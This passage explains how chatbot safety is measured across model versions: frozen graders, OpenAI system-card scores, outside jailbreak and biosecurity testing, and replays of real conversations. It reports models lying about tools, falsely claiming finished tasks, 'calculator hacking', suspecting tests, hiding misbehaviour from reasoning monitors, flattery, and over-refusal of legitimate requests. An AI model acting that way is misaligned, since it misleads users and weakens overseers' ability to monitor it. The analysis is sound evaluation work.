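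Researchers can keep using an old grader only while it remains available. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used 12 fixed essays to check whether its graders had changed during the study. One grader failed on all 12 because its provider had withdrawn access partway through, and the researchers had to finish without it. Hartmann and colleagues recommend models that anyone can download, since a saved copy keeps working after the company stops offering the model.

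### What a frozen grader misses

Freezing a scoring tool also preserves its mistakes. If HELM had frozen the 2020 version of Perspective, its scores would be comparable today, but a chatbot could still lose marks for mentioning an Indonesian football club, and the tool would miss new slurs and coded insults. *DriftGuard* (2026) found that retraining a toxicity classifier on difficult new examples reduced the toxic content it missed, especially where the language had changed most. A company that made no such updates might report a steady or falling rate of unsafe replies while its users saw more of them.

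Keeping the same grader does not guarantee a fair comparison between two chatbots, because its error rates may differ between them. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of the replies could raise the share of harmful replies that a safety grader missed by up to 24 percentage points.

Saving real conversations also creates a privacy problem, because they may contain medical details or confessions that users never expected a company to keep for years. Deleting them at a user's request changes the control set. Hartmann and colleagues avoided part of this problem by publishing scores and record numbers without the texts, but researchers can re-score a text only if its original source still offers it.

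A company can limit these losses by running the frozen grader alongside the current one. The frozen grader provides a continuous record, and the current one applies today's idea of harm. When their trends differ, people should read the replies the graders disagree on, because those may include the old grader's false alarms and new kinds of abuse it was never trained to recognise.

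## Safety scores of successive versions, from developers and outside testers

When OpenAI releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes how the company tested the model and compares its scores with those of earlier versions. It is hard to tell from successive cards whether ChatGPT is getting safer, because OpenAI changes the tests, the graders and the earlier models' scores from one card to the next.

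### Tests made from difficult conversations

OpenAI's older tests of banned content stopped being informative once its models scored almost perfectly on them, because later models had almost no room to do better. OpenAI now relies on its Production Benchmarks, which contain conversations typical of the difficult examples in real use. It built them around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal replies.

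In OpenAI's tests, a language model grades each reply, and the score is the share that don't break OpenAI's rules. A useless reply can pass as long as it is harmless. OpenAI tests the model without the filters that protect ChatGPT users.

The replacement tests also become too easy. On one that simulates long conversations about mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 81.8% and the next two versions scored 100%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company has also retired two tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, because recent models had mastered the tests. Each new test starts a new series of scores, so few series run long enough to compare models released a year apart.

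### Why the gain of October 2025 looks so large

OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 to improve its replies to people in distress. In OpenAI's system card, the mental health score rose from 27.3% for the 15 August version to 92.6% for the updated one. The score for emotional reliance, which covers unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. Scores on eleven older tests in the same card rose by an average of 5.4 percentage points, though the score for extremism fell slightly.

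Larger gains are to be expected on the subjects that the update was meant to fix. These two tests also put the old model at a disadvantage, because OpenAI had just created them around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and then ran the August model on them retrospectively.

A hypothetical example shows how large the disadvantage can be. Two equally safe chatbots are tested on the same 10,000 conversations. Each gives an unsafe reply in 100 of them, including 40 in which both do.

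| Conversations in the test | Old model's safe replies | New model's safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 that defeated the old model | 0% | 60% |
| The 100 that defeated the new model | 60% | 0% |
| All 10,000 | 99% | 99% |

A test built from the old model's failures leaves out the 60 conversations where only the new model fails, so it gives the new model a misleading 60-point lead. Dinan and colleagues' first classifier likewise scored zero on a test made up only of messages it had misclassified.

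GPT-5 certainly improved, but another OpenAI estimate gives some idea of how much the test results exaggerate the improvement. On the mental health test, the share of unsafe replies fell from 72.7% to 7.4%, a reduction of 90%. Across mental health conversations more broadly, OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in replies that fell short of its guidelines. For emotional reliance, the reduction was 95% on the test and about 80% in the broader estimate. The definitions of a bad reply aren't identical, but a 65% reduction leaves more than three times as many failures as a 90% one.

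Tests made from past failures don't always exaggerate the new model's improvement this much. OpenAI measures factual errors on three sets of prompts, one of which consists of conversations where users had reported an error by an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an update released on 6 August, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. If choosing past failures had strongly favored the new model, the gain should have been larger on the user-reported set than on the other two. Perhaps most of the reports concerned models older than GPT-5.5 Instant, in which case the choice of prompts would not have put GPT-5.5 Instant at a particular disadvantage.

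### Small falls that added up

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated 4 May, compares four successive versions of the faster model behind ChatGPT. There was no GPT-5.4 Instant.

| Safe replies, in percent | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 92.3 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 82.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Other sexual content | 93.2 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 80.6 |
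| Gore | 84.4 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 70.3 |
| Extremism | 100 | 98.1 | 100 | 94.3 |
| Self-harm | 83.6 | 93.6 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 92.1 | 95.9 | 92.5 | 93.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 90.7 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 95.7 |

GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.1 in five of the eight categories. But OpenAI described it as comparable to GPT-5.3 except on gore and sexual content, because only those two drops from GPT-5.3 were statistically significant, meaning unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI didn't test the drops from GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 for significance.

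Its method, the exact McNemar test, uses only the conversations on which the two models get different verdicts, and checks whether they favour one model more often than coin tosses would. If there are five such conversations and all favour the old model, the probability of a split that lopsided arising by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. If there are six and all favour the old model, the probability falls to 3.1%, which is below the limit.

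The published scores suggest that the hate test had only about 52 conversations, in which GPT-5.1 gave 48 safe replies and GPT-5.5 gave 43. If so, the fall from 92.3% to 82.7% is a difference of five conversations, too few for any comparison of the two models to reach statistical significance. The drop may well be due to chance, but a test this small also couldn't confirm a real decline of almost ten points.

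The decline on sexual content involving minors is harder to dismiss. That test seems to have used about 116 conversations, of which GPT-5.1 failed nine and GPT-5.5 failed 22. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, even if the two models failed on entirely different conversations, which is the assumption least favourable to finding a difference. GPT-5.3 had already failed 18, so the change from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 looked harmless on its own. The evidence is weaker than the 3% suggests, because the worst decline among eight categories will sometimes be due to chance. Still, OpenAI could have compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.1 using scores it already had.

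OpenAI mainly responds to low scores in this card by saying that the tests leave out a layer of protection. In the product, OpenAI adds a filter meant to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users, and it further restricts sexual content and gore for anyone it believes to be under 18. This reasonably addresses what users see, but it doesn't explain why the model's own replies got worse, and the erotica filter isn't aimed specifically at content involving minors.

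OpenAI also changed the categories, merging "hate" and "harassment" into one test to remove overlaps and renaming "violence" as "gore" without changing what that test measures. In October 2025, the updated GPT-5 had scored 85.3% on non-violent hate, 79.1% on threatening hate and 70.6% on threatening harassment. GPT-5.1 scored 92.3% on the merged test. An average of three scores can't be higher than all of them, so the model, the grader or the selection of conversations must also have changed, but it's impossible to tell which from the published scores.

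### The same models, scored again

OpenAI tested GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant again for the August card. The results support the company's warning that readers shouldn't compare new scores with those from earlier cards, because policies, graders and test conversations change.

| Safe replies, in percent | GPT-5.3, May card | GPT-5.3, August card | GPT-5.5, May card | GPT-5.5, August card |
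|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 90.4 | 100 | 82.7 | 100 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 84.5 | 87.2 | 81.0 | 82.9 |
| Other sexual content | 85.7 | 88.8 | 80.6 | 83.6 |
| Gore | 86.7 | 81.2 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| Self-harm | 88.4 | 84.6 | 87.8 | 84.4 |
| Self-harm, with images | 99.3 | 87.1 | 98.2 | 86.8 |

OpenAI says that it tests the latest version of each earlier model, so the models may have changed a little. That is unlikely to be the main reason the scores changed, because in four of the six rows the two models' scores moved in the same direction by almost the same amount, as one would expect if OpenAI had changed the grader or the conversations.

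Both models now scored 100% on hate, so the apparent decline there disappeared. The decline on gore grew from 16 points to 21, which is good evidence that GPT-5.5 Instant produced more gore than GPT-5.3 Instant.

Comparing scores across the two cards can make an improvement look like a decline. In the August test of self-harm with images, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 86.8%, so the newer model was ahead by about 5.5 points. But GPT-5.5 had scored 98.2% in May, and comparing that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's August score would suggest a fall of about six points.

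OpenAI deserves credit for retesting old models, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommended for toxicity benchmarks. But the August card omits GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had scored higher than GPT-5.5 in several categories. Without new scores for those models, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the longer decline was real.

### The August update

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice before replacing it, and the low scores for sexual content improved. For sexual content involving minors, the May update raised the score from 82.9% to 99.1%. The score fell to 93.9% after the June update and was 92.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

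OpenAI compared Sol only with the June version and found no significant difference in this category. On a test of about 116 conversations, the scores imply one failure for the May version, seven for June and nine for Sol. The difference between May and Sol would be significant whether or not the two models failed on the same conversations. But May had the best of several earlier scores, and using the best score as the baseline exaggerates any decline. The difference is therefore a reason to look again, but it doesn't prove that Sol was worse.

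The problem gets worse as releases become more frequent. OpenAI released at least nine new or updated chat models between May and November 2026, including those described in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). If each of eight successive models gave one more unsafe reply per 116 conversations than the last, no single change would be statistically significant, but the safety score would fall by about seven percentage points in total. Including the same older model in every comparison would reveal this decline.

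GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the June version on gore (76.5%, down from 82.7%) and sexual content (91.4%, down from 97.0%). It also did worse in simulated conversations about self-harm, in which another program plays a user who responds to each reply and tries to get a bad reply.

| Model | Safe messages in simulated self-harm conversations |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 83.9% |
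| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 90.1% |

The share of unsafe messages rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, an increase that OpenAI acknowledges was statistically significant. Sol still did better than every version before June.

OpenAI still released the model, after a trial with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It had given the same assurance in May, when simulated tests showed no significant regression on those subjects. In both system cards, it promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the results from simulated tests and real users differed.

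Results from simulated and real users can differ without either being wrong. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, and few real users may push the model that hard. The product's filters were also presumably on for real users, and a good filter can hide the fact that the model's unfiltered responses have become less safe.

The trial may also have been too small to detect the change. If the new model raised the share of unacceptable replies in conversations about self-harm from 1% to 1.5%, detecting the increase would require about 7,700 replies in those conversations from each model, by the usual sample-size formula. OpenAI has estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or plans, so each model would need about 15 million messages. ChatGPT easily has that much traffic, but OpenAI gives neither the size of its trial nor the rates it observed. The GPT-4o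 rollback showed that a model can have a serious fault despite encouraging results from live users.

The August card was also the first to include tests written for users under 18. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.8% on eating disorders, up from 63.5% for the June version, and 86.5% on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, up from 72.5%. OpenAI describes the second increase as a gain, but also says it found no statistically significant differences in these tests. If the 17-point rise on eating disorders isn't significant, the test was probably very small, or the models often failed on different conversations.

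All of these safety scores come from the models' lowest reasoning settings, which use the least computation before answering. OpenAI chose those settings because most people use them. The scores may not apply to replies at higher settings, which paying customers can select.

### GPT-6

In September 2026, OpenAI renamed its main measure "safe completion rate" and extended it to cover what a model does as well as what it says, because GPT-6 Astra can operate other software. OpenAI reported that Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all its difficult safety conversations. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models released on 22 September, were comparable to their GPT-5.6 namesakes, with no significant regressions in those tests.

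The baseline's name, "GPT-5.6 Sol", refers to two versions. OpenAI released the first in July, with its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The August update gave ChatGPT a different version under the same name, while the July version stayed in use for coding. On a test of medical knowledge for clinicians, the August version scored 54.0 in the August card, but the model called "GPT-5.6 Sol" in the GPT-6 card scored 60.5. The two scores presumably come from different versions or different reasoning settings, so it is risky to add Astra's improvement over "Sol" to Sol's improvement over GPT-5.5 Instant.

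OpenAI's jailbreak tests show a large improvement. The figures below are the share of attacks in which the model refused to give unsafe help.

| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

This test has the same problem as the 2025 mental health test. OpenAI had other models generate attacks designed to get past earlier GPT models, and it says low scores for those models were to be expected. The table is therefore a poor measure of how much safer Astra is than its predecessors.

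The result is better evidence about Astra itself, because half of the attacks came from a model that had not helped create Astra's training data, so Astra could not have learned that model's methods from the data. Astra also did better than the older models in another test, where attackers adapted to each model over several turns, which removes most of the older models' disadvantage. GPT-6 Luna also improved, but OpenAI suspects that part of its score comes from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

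OpenAI handled two other changes well. On 22 September it corrected Astra's health scores, which had come from a wrongly configured test. It also revised several tests of whether models obey restrictions and deal honestly with users, and ran Astra on the revised tests so that readers could compare all three GPT-6 models on the same tests.

### Where outside testers disagree

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether GPT-6 Astra would refuse dangerous biology requests while answering harmless ones. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

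This conflicts with OpenAI's summary, which describes the GPT-6 models as both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests. However, the summary covers sensitive subjects in general, and the results of OpenAI's own biology test moved in the same direction as SecureBio's.

| OpenAI's biology test, model alone | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to severe requests | 94.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
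| Safe replies to requests with good and bad uses | 91.1% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.4% |

A model can become less cautious on most subjects but more cautious on one, such as biology. An overall average will not show this exception, although biologists using the model would notice it immediately.

The gap between OpenAI's 99.8% and SecureBio's 82.9% is more striking, but the two organisations used different requests and counted different things. SecureBio may have included milder or more ambiguous requests. OpenAI's graders assess whether a reply is safe, and a reply that offers only general background can be safe without being a refusal. SecureBio counted a request as refused if the system blocked it or if a panel of language models judged that the reply did not really answer it. When it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that the risk varied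 considerably among replies that weren't refusals. So 82.9% doesn't mean that Astra gave dangerous help in the other 17% of cases.

SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards, while OpenAI's biology table covers the model alone. The added filter should have raised SecureBio's figure, so the gap must come from differences in the choice of requests and the definition of failure.

Some outside results can't be compared with a developer's because the testers count attempts differently. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs the same tests on new releases from several companies and keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data. In its test of attacks seeking help with chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI's adaptive test is stricter, because a model passes only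 if it withstands every attempt in a series. If attempts were independent, ten of them at Gray Swan's rates would produce at least one success about 13% of the time against Astra and about 44% of the time against Gemini.

Using the same tests for every company stops developers from choosing their own, but the results can still be biased. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions. If contestants developed an attack against an older model, that model will tend to look worse than one released after the competition.

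SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes outside tests of the same underlying model with different safeguards switched on. One set of requests concerned ways around the screening meant to keep dangerous biological material from the wrong customers. With OpenAI's separate biology classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused these requests, although earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused under the same conditions. Users could not have seen this change, because with the full safeguards of the finished product the system refused all of the requests throughout the assessment.

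A test of the finished product would have shown no difference between the two generations, even though one of its two layers of protection had almost disappeared. Suppose the classifiers miss one dangerous request in 100. The model then answers one dangerous request in 10,000 if it refuses 99% of those that get through, but one in 100 if it refuses none.

SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request in the same test even without the classifiers, and released the model on 17 November. Most corrections to released chatbots have taken much longer, and this one came before the public had the model. But SecureBio checked the fix with the same test that had exposed the problem, so the perfect score is weaker evidence of how the model handles other kinds of dangerous requests.

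SecureBio could find the fault only because OpenAI let it test the model with the classifiers off, which testers of the public product can't do.

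## Forecasting failures by replaying real conversations

A test built from difficult conversations can rank two models, but it can't be used to predict how often either will fail in ordinary use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method it calls deployment simulation, which forecasts that failure rate before release. The new model answers a large random sample of messages that real users sent to its predecessor, and OpenAI counts the bad replies.

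### How a replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
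4. Fix the instructions of the grader, which is a language model, and count the replies it flags in each category. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader with the same instructions on real conversations with the new model, and compare the two rates.

The researchers tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

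Replaying real conversations removes two causes of false improvement. The new model answers the same messages as the old one, so it can't look safer just because people have stopped provoking it. The same grader scores both models, so a drop in failures can't come from more lenient grading.

The grader's errors remain, and they may affect one model more than the other. The replay also can't show how users would react to the new model, because it stops after a single reply and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If the old model talked someone out of a delusion in its third reply, but the new one would have encouraged the delusion for weeks, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks, the replay would pick up at most one bad reply, in a conversation where the user had already given up the delusion. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several exchanges didn't noticeably improve their forecasts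 in early experiments, but they give no figures.

Some replies also depend on tools outside the conversation. If the old model searched the web in January, the new one may find different pages in March, or the replay may have no working search tool.

### How close the forecasts came

For nine kinds of banned content, OpenAI could compare the replays with its tests built from difficult prompts. Over three launches, 13 of the rates for this content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while the difficult prompts did so for seven (54%).

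The gap is only limited evidence that the replays predict better. Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test therefore predicted no change. One method was right and the other wrong in only five of the 13 cases. The replays were right in all five, but if the methods were equally good, a split this lopsided would occur by chance 6.25% of the time. With the smaller changes included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

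Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across all 20 categories and three launches. Some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replays, compared with about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

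The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

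The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the replays had predicted. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The replays predicted a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have given about 13 replies encouraging emotional reliance per 100,000. The replays predicted slightly fewer, but the actual figure was 32. Of the 11 forecasts for harmful content, eight underestimated the rate, two overestimated it and one was exact.

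OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the launches. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

### Assuming that nothing changes

Before GPT-5.4's release, the researchers publicly registered the tests their forecasts would have to pass. The replays failed the main test, which was to predict more accurately than assuming that every rate would stay the same. They came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their overall score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the replays about 66% of the time.

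The score gives most weight to common misbehaviour, so a few categories determined the result. The replays came out behind because of their bad forecast for fabricated facts, though their good forecast for lying about tools kept the gap from being much larger.

Williams and colleagues point out that the replays did better where rates changed more. The replays forecast more accurately than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. However, nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, and selecting them afterwards puts a baseline that assumes no change at a disadvantage.

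The second test compared the replays with rates estimated from difficult prompts, and its result depends on which forecasts one uses. The forecasts the team filed on 6 March, before GPT-5.4's release, did not pass. The team then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. These passed easily. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their data, both of which had favoured the replays. Correcting them left a narrow pass (*p* = 0.047), which the researchers say no one should treat as confirmation.

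To find out where the errors came from, the team also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced GPT-5.4's real rates, but most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from the simulation and not from changes in what users asked. The researchers suspect the software that generated the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's and which they have since fixed. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This estimate is encouraging, but it still has to be tested on a later launch.

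### Rates that move while the model stays the same

The researchers also tracked the rates weekly. In the median category, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. Only the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

Users may not be the only cause of the variation. OpenAI edits the system prompt and adjusts other settings while a model is in service, so the same model may behave differently in October than in August. Some of the variation is presumably noise. The GPT-5 sample averages about 14,000 conversations a week, so misbehaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear once or twice in a typical week, and its measured rate could double by chance.

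Whatever the cause, the finding casts doubt on simple before-and-after claims. Suppose an old model's weekly rates are 12, 20, 15 and 24 unsafe replies per 100,000, and the new model's rate is 14 in its first week. A company could compare the old model's last week with the new model's first and report a 42% improvement, even though the old model's rate had been as low as 12 without any retraining. Showing several weeks of rates for each model would expose the problem. Randomly assigning users to the two models during the same weeks would avoid it, as would replaying the same messages through both.

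OpenAI used the last of these methods for GPT-5.6. In the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answer the same GPT-5.5 conversations, so any flaw in the simulation that affects both models equally cancels out. The card forecast 40% more banned sexual content from Sol (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%) and roughly 40% fewer bad replies about mental health. No other changes were significant, even though the test was lenient, with a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category. If the card covered the same 11 kinds of harmful content as the June study, about one false alarm would be normal.

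However, the graders are fixed only within each study. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break the harassment rules. In June, the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6. The June comparison found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, even though the second forecast was 85% lower than the first. OpenAI explains that it had changed the simulation too much since April to fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened. That check is the final step of the method and makes a forecast more useful than a test score.

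### Replaying work that depends on tools

Missing tool state matters most for coding agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in a single task. OpenAI can't run an unreleased model on live systems to see whether it deletes something, so a second language model simulates the tools' responses. At first, when a judge had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Williams and colleagues then gave the second model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge chose the simulated record 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

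Realism matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. A detector classified 5.1% of replayed ordinary chats as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests.

The results for GPT-6 Astra were less reassuring. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Excluding every task where either model showed such signs did not narrow the gap in misbehaviour, which suggests that Astra didn't do better because it suspected a test. This check can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

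### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations. To test how well outsiders could predict failures without them, the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, through three GPT-5 models. The predicted failure rates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

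That is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old, but the averages include some very large errors. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the work to five models and found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider who measures 10 unsafe replies in 100,000 should therefore allow for a real rate of anything from one to 110. The errors were far larger for misbehaviour linked to tools and long tasks, which is unsurprising because about two thirds of the conversations contain at most two user messages.

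Replaying WildChat conversations revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though the original conversations could not have contained such behavior. An outside group with access to the model could have found the problem the same way.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when they look for dishonesty. Hiding it raised the average error for the dishonesty categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, a difference that may be due to chance. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, hiding the reasoning reduced accuracy most for concealed uncertainty, as one would expect, since a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

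They also replayed 10,000 of the conversations through 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as judge. The ranking closely matched one from Petri, a testing tool made by Anthropic. Sheahan and Carroll concede that the judge may have favoured its own company's models. Replacing it with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could share the bias, so a judge from another company would have been a better check. Only OpenAI has published a comparison of WildChat's predictions with real failure rates, so people outside those companies don't know whether the predictions hold for the other three companies' models.

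### Rare failures and missing users

OpenAI says its replays can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Yet ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, so even if each user had just one conversation a week, such a failure would happen at least 70 times a week.

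The researchers suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the imbalance. Pernice and Aranguri instead use a version of the model with less safety training, which companies often have and in which rare harms are common enough to count. By blending the two versions' word scores, they estimated the rate of rare harmful behaviour in a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, from a thirtieth of the usual number of replies. Neither method helps if a new feature causes a kind of failure that old conversations never provoke.

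Privacy rules also leave gaps in the sample. OpenAI replays conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it excludes temporary chats, business accounts and anything with an attached file. People in distress may be especially likely to use temporary chats or opt out. Comparing the forecast with rates measured after release can't reveal this gap, because those rates come from the same kinds of conversation.

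Removing personal details can also distort the measurement. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reported an apparent rise in fabricated facts but suspected that its privacy processing was causing false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other.

### Grading by the developer

The method tests whether replays predict what the grader will flag later, but the grader can misjudge replies in both the replays and the later conversations. If it catches only half of the unsafe replies, a forecast of 10 and a measured rate of 10 will match even though the true rate is 20. OpenAI wrote the rules, built the grader and holds the conversations. It publishes only totals, so outsiders can't read a sample of the replies and judge for themselves.

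A fixed grader that relies on a model's written reasoning can produce a false improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal its own misbehaviour in that reasoning, so such a grader could flag fewer dishonest replies from Astra even if Astra were no more honest.

None of the 20 categories covers flattery in general, the fault that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update in 2025. Unless the company adds such a category, noticing a repeat would depend on the automatic search for new misbehaviour. The paper's evidence that this search works comes from one relatively common fault, calculator hacking, which the researchers already knew about when they tested the search.
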